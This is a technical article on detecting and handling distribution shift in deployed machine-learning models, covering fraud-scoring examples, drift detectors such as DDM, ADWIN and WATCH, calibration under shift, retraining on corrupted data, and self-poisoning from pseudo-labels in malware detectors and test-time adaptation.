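| Assumption | Weights on the old payments | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | foreign × 1.5, domestic × 0.99 | 247 |
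| Label shift | fraudulent × 11.4, honest × 0.98 | about 2,260 |

The label-shift figure is so high because about half of the old frauds were foreign, compared with only 1.9 percent of honest payments. For an increase in fraud alone to raise the foreign share of payments from 2 to 3 percent, fraud would have to reach about 2.3 percent of all payments. A model that approved every payment would have an error rate of 0.25 percent under covariate shift and 2.3 percent under label shift.

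Garg and colleagues construct a similar example, with inputs drawn from two bell curves, in which the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier, so no single method can be right in both cases. A fraud analyst might reasonably guess that the extra foreign payments come from holidaymakers, but can't confirm this from the payments alone.

Both assumptions can also be false. When the gang in the earlier case raised the foreign fraud rate to 20 percent, foreign payments stayed at 2,000 and the true number of frauds was 498. Since the inputs had not changed, every weight would be 1, and both methods would estimate the old figure of 198 frauds.

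Reweighting old data to correct for covariate shift also requires that the data contain every kind of input that now appears. The developers of the Air Force's target-recognition program, for instance, may have had no labelled overhead images to give more weight to.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method, called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate on old labelled data. The team finds the confidence level that 10 percent of those examples fall below, say 0.7. If 25 percent of the new examples fall below 0.7, the team estimates that accuracy has dropped to 75 percent. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Garg and colleagues say that every such method, including this one, must fail on some shifts. It would detect no change in the gift card example, for instance.

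### Tests on images, stocks and loans

Sanderink tested this limit with a second model that predicts how wrong the first one is likely to be on each input. If those predictions were accurate, their average over a batch should show when the first model was failing.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad batch gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

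The first test used 10,000 small photographs, which a classifier recognised with 93.9 percent accuracy when clean. Applying 19 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity produced 95 damaged batches. Sanderink called a batch "broken" if the classifier's loss was more than twice its level on clean images, as it was for 78 batches. The pooled warning score separated broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. Since every batch was corrupted, this result shows that the score separated severe damage from mild damage, not damaged images from clean ones.

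Sanderink then kept the clean images unchanged and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's loss varied greatly, but the warning score was identical every time and its AUROC was exactly 0.500. The score never uses the labels, so this result was guaranteed. It illustrates the proof but is not independent evidence for it.

Seven other label-free measures behaved the same way. Each reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at spotting low accuracy on the corrupted images and exactly 0.500 on the relabelled ones. One was the rate at which two models disagree. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, recommends this rate as the most promising signal when fraudsters imitate honest customers. The proof supports Sanderink here, because two fixed models that see the same payments as before will disagree exactly as often as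 before. Disagreement can help only if the fraudsters' imitation is imperfect, or if at least one of the models has since learned from new labels.

The stock-market test is less artificial. Sanderink's model ranked up to 100 AI-linked US stocks by expected return. In 2021 and 2024, its 90-day rankings stopped being useful, although market volatility gave no clear warning. Over 1,865 trading days, the pooled warning score identified days with bad 20-day rankings with an AUROC of only about 0.55. The AUROC was 0.75 in the first months of 2024, when the inputs were also shifting. That period covers only 84 days, but it suggests that label-free signals can help when a change in the answers coincides with a change in the inputs.

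Partial outcomes worked better. Sanderink checked each ranking after five trading days instead of the full 20, comparing it with the returns so far and adding up the shortfalls. This detected breakdowns in the 20-day rankings with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waited for the full outcomes. Of 21 breakdowns with no prior rise in input drift, the early check caught 10 and the slower monitor caught five. When both caught one, the early check typically did so 25 trading days sooner.

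These results come from historical simulations on a single hand-picked group of stocks, and the 0.796 is not comparable with the 0.955 for images because the tasks differ. Still, they suggest that the bank could use early complaints from cardholders, some of which arrive within hours. These complaints contain information about the correct answers that no amount of payment data can replace. The sample is skewed because people who check their statements daily complain first, so the bank would need to compare early complaints with those from previous months rather than treat them as a fraud rate.

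In consumer credit, a loan's outcome can take one to three years to become known. Solozobov tested four monitors that don't use loan outcomes on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 through the lending platform LendingClub. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, then used the monitors to check later years for changes in the borrowers' characteristics and in the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. To simulate concept drift, he flipped the recorded outcomes of 3 percent of loans in 2009, rising to 25 percent from 2013 onward.

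Flipping the labels did not change the four monitors' readings at all in any of the ten years. As with the shuffled photographs, this is true by construction, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software. The readings did change over time, however, because the borrowers and lending standards had changed. From 2012 onward, all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds, with or without the flipped labels.

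A lender watching that dashboard would have seen a critical alert every year from 2011 to 2018 and learned nothing from it about the flipped outcomes. Solozobov reports the same problem in a companion test on about 590,000 online card payments. The payments hardly changed over six months, so the monitors would have raised no alert while the fraud labels were flipped. The alerts differed because the customers changed in one dataset and not in the other, and this difference was unrelated to the flipped labels.

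### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and the average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy if the model is *calibrated* on the new data. A calibrated model is right on 90 percent of the answers to which it gives 90 percent confidence, and likewise at every other level. But a team that has labels only for older data cannot check whether the model is calibrated on the new data.

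A model's confidence can rise as it goes wrong. Suppose a fraud model computes the log-odds that a payment is fraudulent as 1 − 0.1 × the account's age in months. (Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 percent chance, and large negative values mean a chance close to zero.) For an account two months old, the log-odds are 0.8, a 69 percent chance of fraud. A supplier's feed then starts sending the age in days, so the same account shows up as 60. The log-odds fall to −5, and the model classifies the payment as honest with 99.3 percent confidence. In a model of this form, confidence keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary between "fraud" and "honest", even where the training data had no examples.

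Engineers usually correct a model's confidence after training. In *temperature scaling*, for instance, they divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out labelled data. That number may not suit the data if they later change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) was an early large-scale comparison of such methods on data that differed from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues found that traditional corrections after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

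Calibration has improved since then. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and combining three models improved calibration further. Combining two training techniques that discourage extreme confidence halved the calibration error on two of the datasets when no correction was applied after training.

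These gains often involved trade-offs. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This reduced calibration errors on shifted data but increased them on familiar data in several tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other methods. Knowing how far the data have shifted would therefore help a team choose a correction, but teams seldom know this. For combined models, adding texture pictures often made the results worse, so the advice for single models doesn't carry over to them.

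In Sanderink's more recent image test, average confidence was off from true accuracy by a mean of 22.6 percentage points on the corrupted batches, because the classifier was overconfident. Garg and colleagues' threshold method was off by 6.1 points. Average confidence still ranked the batches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. It fell when accuracy fell, but by far too little. A team could use it to decide which of several cameras to inspect first, but would be badly misled if it read the figure as the share of correct answers.

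Even these results come from favourable conditions, because the right answers stayed the same. Researchers often design their tests this way. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a paper on calibration under covariate shift, uses photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and holds back one style for testing. A sketch of a dog still shows a dog, so a better method might recover the right confidence from the images.

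The gift card scores, however, cannot be corrected from the payments alone. A score of 0.01 was perfectly calibrated when 10 in 1,000 purchases were fraudulent, but the same score on the same purchases is 49 percentage points too low when 500 are fraudulent.

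## How drift alarms work and how often they mislead

A drift detector can flag changes only in the data it receives. One kind tracks which predictions were right or wrong, so it has to wait for labels. Another compares new inputs with old ones and can run immediately. Newer detectors are designed to raise an alarm only when a change does harm.

### Detectors that track errors

MOA's textbook chapter *Dealing with Change* describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which takes as input a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. After *t* cases, DDM computes the error rate *p* and its standard deviation *s* = √(p(1 − p)/t). It also stores the lowest error rate so far, p_min, with its standard deviation, s_min. DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min. The system then discards the model and builds a new one from the cases received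 since the warning.

Because *p* covers every case since the last change, DDM reacts more slowly after a long quiet period. Suppose the error rate has held steady at 10 percent, which is also the stored minimum, and then doubles. DDM needs about 240 more cases to declare a change if 1,000 came before, 640 if 10,000 did, and 1,900 if 100,000 did. Early in a stream, DDM can react far too quickly. With a true error rate of 3 percent, the first 30 cases contain no error about 40 percent of the time. If DDM starts testing at that point, the stored minimum and its standard deviation are both zero, so the next error sets off an alarm.

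The Page–Hinkley test adapts a quality-control method from 1954. *NOMAD* (2025), a paper on choosing models for data streams, gives the usual form. The test keeps a running sum,

S = Σ (error − average error so far − tolerance),

and raises an alarm when S climbs more than a set threshold above its lowest point. CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, uses a default tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50. If the error rate goes from 10 to 20 percent, each case adds about 0.095, and the alarm takes roughly 500 cases.

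With the default tolerance, a rise in the error rate of less than half a percentage point does not increase the sum on average. The gift card gang in the earlier example added 490 errors to 100,000 daily payments, a rise of 0.49 points, so the sum would tend to fall slightly even if the bank immediately learned the right answer for every payment.

The threshold also ignores how noisy the numbers are. In a sample program from CapyMOA's documentation, a stream of zeros and ones jumps to random values between 4 and 7. The detector raises an alarm 15 items later and another about 670 items after that, although nothing else has changed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that the drift literature hardly discusses this kind of variation. The older quality-control version of the test first divides each deviation by its usual standard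 deviation.

### The ADWIN rule in full

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how fast the data change. The detector keeps a window of recent results and shortens it when the old and new parts disagree. After each new result, it does the following:

1. Add the result to the window, which now holds *n* results.
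2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compute the error rate in each.
3. Compute m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and the cut-off ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)). Here δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts at each step.
4. If the two error rates differ by more than ε, report a change and drop the oldest results.
5. Repeat with the other possible splits.

To save time and memory, the program groups results into buckets and tests only the splits between buckets.

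Suppose δ is 0.002 and the window holds 10,000 results with a 10 percent error rate. If the rate then jumps to 20 percent, ADWIN needs about 920 new results to report the change. If the rate rises by only 2 points, waiting longer does not help much, because with 10,000 older results *m* stays below 10,000 and ε never falls below 0.029. Only a chance fluctuation would set off the alarm. A longer history makes ADWIN more sensitive. With 30 days of history, or 3 million payments, it would detect the gift card gang after about 560,000 new payments, or between five and six days' worth, counted from when their labels arrive.

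Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* prints *m* at twice the value above, but the Hoeffding inequality behind the rule requires the smaller one. The paper states two guarantees. If the error rate is constant, the probability of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. If the two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ. The first guarantee is weaker than it looks, because at δ = 0.002 it would permit 20 false alarms in 10,000 steps. In practice the number is usually far lower, because the inequality is so conservative.

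Both guarantees assume independent results, but fraud tends to come in bursts. Dasari tried ADWIN on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 card payments, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 configurations, ADWIN used up its retraining budget before the point where the test placed the change. Dasari counts these as false alarms and attributes them to the rarity of fraud, which makes the errors erratic. Some of the alarms may have been correct, since real fraud can change at any time. ADWIN also raises an alarm when a model improves, because it responds to changes in the error rate in either direction.

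### Detectors that compare inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one column at a time. For the payment amount, it computes the share of old payments and the share of new payments below each amount, then takes the largest gap between the two shares.

Some distance measures can compare many columns at once but become slow on large samples. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) speed them up by working in batches. They measure the distances from batches of training data to batches of known reference data and to batches of new data, then use a t-test to test whether the two sets of distances differ. They accept that without labels, a test can detect a change in the right answers only if the inputs also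 change, in line with the proof in the previous section.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. An engineer labels last month's payments "old" and this week's "new", mixes them, and trains a model to predict the label. If it does no better than chance on payments held back from training, the inputs look unchanged. This method can detect changes in combinations of columns that each look normal. But the classifier can also succeed by using a column that has nothing to do with meaningful drift, such as a transaction number that increases with every payment, so engineers have to remove such columns first.

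The IEEE-CIS data are a real example of inputs changing without clear harm. When Dasari compared the two halves of the data, 190 of the 428 features had shifted at a significance level of 0.001. Chance alone would account for less than one. Yet the tests showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

The size of the dataset explains part of this. With about 295,000 payments in each half, a gap of half a percentage point is enough for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to report a shift at that level. The test shows that a difference is real, but the difference may be tiny or in columns the model hardly uses. A bank that ran all 428 tests daily would also get an alarm purely by chance every two or three days.

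### Detectors meant to ignore harmless changes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors, as Sanderink did. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as they mostly rank high-error cases above low-error ones. Using old labelled data, the researchers choose one cut-off for high true error and another for high predicted error, above which a case is flagged. They aim to catch as many high-error cases as possible while limiting the share of flagged cases that are harmless, to 20 percent in their example.

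After deployment, the detector tracks the share of cases it flags. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of that share exceeds a cautious high estimate of the old share of large errors by more than a tolerance. These estimates remain valid however often the team checks them, so daily checks do not add false alarms.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the ranking on four datasets, including Californian house prices and bicycle rentals. They withheld much of the data on certain groups during training, so that the first model would do badly on those groups, and later brought them back. The error predictor explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors, but it flagged 40 to 90 percent of the high-error cases. Usually less than 25 percent of the flagged cases were harmless.

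This set-up suits the method because the mix of cases changed but the right answers did not. The limit on false alarms also depends on assuming that harmless cases with a high predicted error do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues say this assumption does not always hold exactly, but they found only small violations.

The test uses the average since deployment, which delays alarms for models that have been running for a long time. Suppose the share of large errors rises from 10 to 20 percent after 10,000 cases and the tolerance is 5 points. The average does not pass the alarm threshold of 15 percent until another 10,000 cases have arrived.

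*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels instead. Each new case gets a score for how badly the true answer fits the prediction, such as the distance between the two. The detector computes a p-value, the share of scores in a reference set that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

WATCH turns this into a betting game that starts with one unit of money. One possible bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each p-value p. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches an amount c is at most 1/c. Setting the alarm at 100 units therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 percent, however long the run lasts. If a change pushes all the p-values into the lower half of their range, this bet reaches 100 units after about 21 cases.

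A plain version of the game would raise an alarm at any change in the data. WATCH reweights the reference cases to allow for mild covariate shift and runs a second game on the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis. An influx of young adults, whom the model already handles well, should not raise an alarm, but an influx of patients much older than any in the training data should. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the main game raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, which points to concept drift. But the hospital has to know who developed sepsis before it can compute the scores.

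### Oda's benchmark

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared these approaches on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with any change placed at case 10,000. In the SEA streams, the threshold that separates the classes moved, and in the STAGGER streams, a new rule replaced the old one. A third kind of stream changed only the inputs, and a fourth did not change at all. Oda generated ten versions of each. A simple model that learned after every case supplied the errors for the detectors that need them. With default settings, the results were as follows:

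| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM (a relative of DDM) | 100% | no figure | no figure |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Old-or-new classifier | 0% | 100% of concept drifts | 1,000 |
| WATCH (Oda's version) | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's method | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

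Oda reports a false-alarm rate of 80 percent for DDM on the unchanged streams alone. Among the older detectors, DDM and EDDM gave false alarms on unchanged streams at every setting Oda tried, and Page–Hinkley stopped giving them only at a threshold where it missed every SEA change. The old-or-new classifier missed every concept drift, as the earlier proof implies.

Oda's method trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new, one on the inputs alone and the other on the inputs plus the correct answers. If the second classifier does better, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed. The method made no errors in 40 runs, but that result calls for some caution because Oda chose the streams and was testing his own method. The true error rate could also still be up to about 9 percent. The one real dataset, on insects, had five documented changes, and other measures that used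 the answers detected them too.

Late labels delayed the detection of concept drift by as many cases as the labels were late. Oda's detector found the drift after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. This is the most important finding for slow labels, and it depends less on whose method won. The late labels did not delay alarms about the inputs.

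### Results on real data

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then inserted a change at a random point. A detector that monitored only the inputs had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 when they rearranged the columns, and 0 when they swapped labels.

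The detectors that track errors gave many false alarms. A detector called GMA caught almost every change, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms were right, so a team would investigate 12 to 20 alarms for each real change. When labels changed gradually, SEED, one of the best detectors overall, caught 59 percent of the changes, and only 23 percent of its alarms were right. The model in these tests kept learning from labels it received immediately, so it may have adapted to some of the missed changes before they did much damage.

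Page–Hinkley ranked near the bottom here even after tuning, although it did fairly well in Oda's tests. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show how such contradictions arise. On one artificial stream, DDM gave a false alarm about every 238,000 cases when it monitored a simple probability model, and about every 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. In their full comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure. A published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide for the bank, which would do better to replay its own labelled history through the detector.

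### Changes too gradual to trigger an alarm

Detectors also miss slow changes. In tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, ADWIN caught 55 percent of changes when columns switched places suddenly and 10 percent when they switched gradually. Iovine and colleagues also found that streams with gradual drift were mostly the hardest.

As in the retraining tests described earlier, ADWIN misses a slow rise in errors because the contrast between periods is too small. Some monitoring set-ups make the problem worse by moving the reference period forward. Suppose a team compares each month's error rate with the previous month's and sets its alarm at a 2-point rise. If the rate increases by 1 point a month, it can go from 5 to 17 percent in a year without triggering an alarm. Using last year's figures as a fixed reference would expose the rise by the third month, though it would also flag ordinary seasonal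 changes.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

The right response depends on the kind of drift. Concept drift requires retraining on new labels, while a mild covariate shift needs at most recalibrating the model or reweighting its training data. If the new inputs barely overlap with the old ones, as in the Air Force test, someone has to collect and label new examples.

In Oda's experiments, each retraining used 2,000 labels, which would take an investigator about 330 hours at ten minutes per label. On the streams where only the inputs changed, retraining after every alarm raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. On the STAGGER streams, however, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent, so ignoring all alarms would have done much more harm than answering a few useless ones.

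Detectors that track errors do not separate these cases, because errors can rise for either reason. They also count a prediction as wrong whenever it disagrees with the recorded label. If the disputes office had a backlog, they would therefore count some of the model's correct fraud warnings as errors, which could set off the alarm. Under Oda's scheme, this would count as concept drift, and the recommended response would be to retrain on the bad labels.

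### Fewer false alarms, at a price

Defenders of drift alarms can fairly reply that many false alarms come from careless statistics. A team that runs a test every day at the 5 percent level has a 79 percent chance of a false alarm within 30 days. The betting approach avoids this build-up. Oda tested a version of his own method that uses it and recorded no false alarms, but reported 20 percent more delay than with repeated ordinary tests. In a separate comparison, clear changes took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to detect, so the added delay seems to vary.

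The guarantees also depend on their assumptions. In Oda's version of WATCH, two of five unchanged streams set off an alarm at every threshold he tried, up to 10,000. This is consistent with the theorem of Prinster and colleagues, which requires correct weights, because Oda's program had to estimate them and used a different alarm statistic. A bank would also have to estimate its weights. Even when the guarantees hold, limiting false alarms does not limit missed changes or ensure that a detected shift is harmful, and the shift in the IEEE-CIS data was harmless.

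A slightly longer detection delay would still be worthwhile for the bank. ADWIN would need five or six days of labelled payments to detect the gift card gang, so a 20 percent increase would add about one day, and the labels already arrive a month or more late.

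## Retraining on corrupted data and on the model's own guesses

Nightly retraining runs whether or not a drift alarm has gone off. Until somebody intervenes, each new model learns from the data the bank recorded that day, including any errors. A team that is still waiting for labels may also use the model's own predictions as training labels, and repeated updates can then multiply the model's mistakes.

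### A fault that does damage twice

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe the first problem at Meta, Facebook's parent company. They imagine a new release of the Facebook app in which the audio does not work. The model that ranks the news feed uses audio-related columns, such as whether the sound is muted, and these are now wrong for everyone who has installed the release. Events then run as follows:

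1. The live model still expects working audio, so it ranks posts badly for the affected users.
2. The next retraining fits a new model to the corrupted columns. Its accuracy may partly recover, because it has learned what people click on when the audio data are broken.
3. Engineers repair the audio, and the columns regain their old meaning.
4. The live model has learned the broken meaning, so accuracy falls again.

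A model that nobody had retrained would have recovered at step 3.

The length of the second fall depends on the training window. Suppose the audio is broken for three days and the team trains every night on the latest seven days. Models trained on at least one day of broken audio are live for the last two days of the fault and for seven days after the repair. Training on only the latest day would cut the period after the repair to one day, but such a short window has the sampling error described earlier.

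Frequent retraining makes this kind of accident more likely. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers often take longer to find and fix a bug than the few hours or days between retrainings, so the corrupted data get into a model before the repair. The new model still tends to pass the usual check on held-out rows, because those rows come from the same corrupted days.

### Keeping bad days out of the training data

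At Meta's scale, blocking retraining whenever data are faulty would soon leave the live model out of date. One model can use tens of thousands of columns, and on most days a bug has corrupted a few of them, usually without harming accuracy. Meta's engineers first tried an alert for any column whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30 percent, but it went off so often that they silenced it.

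Shankar and colleagues then built a method called GATE, which works in four steps:

1. It summarises each column of the day's data with six statistics: the share of filled-in values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the commonest value, and the distance from the previous day's distribution.
2. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the previous seven days.
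3. It groups columns that usually move together and averages the deviations within each group, so that a hundred related audio columns do not produce a hundred alarms.
4. It compares the result with the most similar earlier days and raises an alarm if even those are far away. An ordinary Saturday can therefore match earlier weekends, although it looks unlike Friday.

The test used two sets of Instagram data, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 columns. A day counted as bad if the click model's loss, its calibration or the number of clicks worsened by more than a set amount. Shankar and colleagues set each method to catch 90 percent of bad days (its recall) and compared precision, the share of alarms that were right. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an existing method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times.

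A monitor that raised an alarm every day would have a precision equal to the share of bad days, which was 17 to 33 percent in the first dataset and 44 to 59 percent in the second, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count. The second dataset therefore left less room to improve on that baseline. The test was also small. A month with 17 percent bad days has about five of them, so 90 percent recall means catching all five.

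GATE also helped engineers diagnose a drop in one model's performance. They had spent several days looking for the cause in a dataset where most of the roughly 10,000 columns looked abnormal in some way. The group of columns that GATE ranked as most abnormal was mostly audio data, which pointed to a sound bug.

Since GATE examines only the input columns, it would miss bad labels, such as those from a backlog in the bank's disputes office. It also cannot distinguish a bug from a real change. If customers have suddenly changed their habits, blocking that day's data keeps out what the model needs to learn, so somebody still has to find out what happened.

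### How a model poisons itself

Pseudo-labels carry a different risk because the errors come from the model itself. Suppose a malware detector gives each app a score and sets its cut-off halfway between the average scores of the harmless and malicious apps in its training data. It starts with 300 harmless apps that average 0 and 300 malicious ones that average 10, all correctly labelled, so the cut-off is 5. The team then retrains it every month on the labels it predicts.

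1. In the first month, 100 malicious apps of a new type score 4. The detector labels them harmless, and they join the training data. The "harmless" average rises to 1 and the cut-off to 5.5.
2. In the second month, 100 malicious apps score 5.2. The original detector would have caught them, but the retrained one labels them harmless. The "harmless" average rises to 1.84 and the cut-off to 5.92.
3. In the third month, malicious apps that score 5.8 get through as well.

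Researchers call this *self-poisoning*. Without updates, the detector would have missed the first 100 apps and caught the rest. The team would see nothing wrong, because the detector generated its own training labels and its predictions match them.

The same detector also shows why people use pseudo-labels. Suppose harmless apps score between −3 and 3 and malicious ones between 7 and 13, and new programming habits raise every score by 1 point a month. A frozen detector starts to flag harmless apps in the third month and flags all of them by the eighth. If the team instead retrains the detector each month on the detector's own labels for the newest apps, the cut-off rises by 1 point each time and the detector makes no mistakes. The updates have to be frequent, because after eight months without one, every app would get a "malicious" pseudo-label. Retraining on pseudo-labels can therefore keep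 up with gradual change that leaves the two classes separate, but it reinforces the error when a new threat scores below the cut-off.

Teams usually keep only the pseudo-labels that the model assigns with high confidence. This removes many errors if confidence is a good predictor of accuracy, but it often becomes a poor one after the data changes.

### Malware detectors that label their own data

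DroidEvolver was an early test of self-labelling in Android malware detection. As Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *MORPH*, it kept a pool of five simple models and labelled each new app with their combined prediction. It then retrained any model that had strayed from the group, and needed no human labels after the initial training. But if only one model recognised a new threat, the system could treat that model as outdated and retrain it on the majority's mistake.

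Kan and colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver in 2021. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), its performance dropped suddenly and severely through self-poisoning once the test data had a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but it also deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

ADAPT addresses that failure. It retrains every month on the original, correctly labelled data together with the new pseudo-labels, and it uses different confidence thresholds for harmless and malicious labels. On one dataset, an app needed at least 96 percent confidence to enter the training data as harmless but only 63 to 70 percent to enter as malicious. The reasoning is that malware authors try to make their apps look harmless, while makers of ordinary apps have no reason to imitate malware. ADAPT also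 trains on blends of pairs of examples, which makes the model's confidence more reliable.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. Apart from DroidEvolver++, every column uses XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

| Dataset | Never retrained | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
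| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

DroidEvolver++ did worse on all five datasets than an XGBoost model that was never updated, although part of that gap may come from its simpler underlying models. ADAPT improved on the frozen model every time. It helped most on the Android data, where malware had changed most, but there it still fell more than 11 points short of retraining on true labels. On EMBER it did slightly better than retraining on true labels, probably because the comparison model was trained without the blended examples.

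ADAPT slows self-poisoning but does not end it. On APIGraph, it cut the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 42.7 to 22.2 percent, but the share of harmless apps flagged as malware rose from 0.97 to 2.26 percent. Alam and colleagues traced the false alarms to harmless apps that had entered the training data labeled as malware. These errors became more common over time, especially after the fourth year.

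They also tested adding a few true labels each month. With correct labels for 50 randomly chosen apps a month, XGBoost scored 62.5 on Drebin. With labels for the 50 apps it was least certain about, it scored 81.3, and adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised that only to 81.7. This experiment was tuned separately, and 81.3 is higher even than the 68.3 in the table for retraining on all the true labels, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Within this experiment, though, labeling the least certain apps instead of random ones improved the score far more than adding pseudo-labels did.

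Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, try to stop errors from passing from one month to the next. Their system for Windows malware starts afresh at each update, in three steps:

1. It turns the bytes of each file into a small grey image and trains a model on old labelled images and new unlabelled ones together. The training favours features that look the same in both periods, so that what the model learned from the old labels carries over.
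2. The model labels the new files. The system keeps a label only if the model is at least 95 percent confident and the file resembles others with the same label.
3. A separate model trains on the old true labels and the surviving pseudo-labels, using a map of the paths that each program can take when it runs.

Li and Bertino trained the system on malware from March to May 2024 and tested it on later months, up to December. Each month, 27 to 50 percent of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The filter in the second step kept 61 percent of the new files and raised label accuracy from 79.8 to 88.2 percent, so about one in eight labels was still wrong. The final model averaged 82 percent accuracy, which was 7.6 to 12.6 points better than models without updates and at most 4 points worse than models with true labels for every new file.

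The harmless files had no dates, so the test assumed that ordinary software did not change. The method also assumes that the new data contain no new classes, and it seems to need at least 244 new files in each class. When Li and Bertino used it to sort files into seven malware families and a harmless class, some of which had far fewer files than that, its accuracy was only 52.9 percent, lower than that of an earlier system given ten true labels per class. On the 2024 data, LFreeDA performed about as well as that earlier system did with 300 true labels. At ten minutes a label, 300 labels would take an analyst about 50 hours, which many organisations could spare.

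### Updating on every batch

Test-time adaptation is the extreme form of rapid updating, in which the deployed model changes with every batch of inputs without waiting for labels. Without labels, however, the method cannot detect whether the correct answers have changed. Researchers test it mostly on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered photographs, where the correct answers stay the same.

The best-known method, Tent, works by *entropy minimisation*. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

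H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and *p* is the probability that the model gives each one. If a model gives a photograph a 60 percent chance of showing a dog and 40 percent of showing a cat, the entropy is 0.67. At 90 and 10 percent it is 0.33, and at 100 and 0 percent it is zero. After each batch, Tent adjusts some of the model's settings to lower the entropy of its predictions.

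This often helps at first, because it makes the model more confident in many answers that were already likely to be right. But the formula doesn't include the correct answers. If the model favors "dog" for a photograph of a cat, lowering the entropy will usually make it more confident in "dog". A model that answers "dog" to every photograph with complete certainty has zero entropy, the best possible score.

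Models do drift towards that state. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) define a model as *collapsed* when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. Earlier tests were too short to reveal many collapses, so they built a benchmark of 7.5 million images per run, ten times the previous length. The damage to the images gradually changes from one kind to another, while the difficulty stays constant.

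They also proposed RDumb, a deliberately crude remedy that adapts the model but restores its original settings after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table shows average accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
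| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

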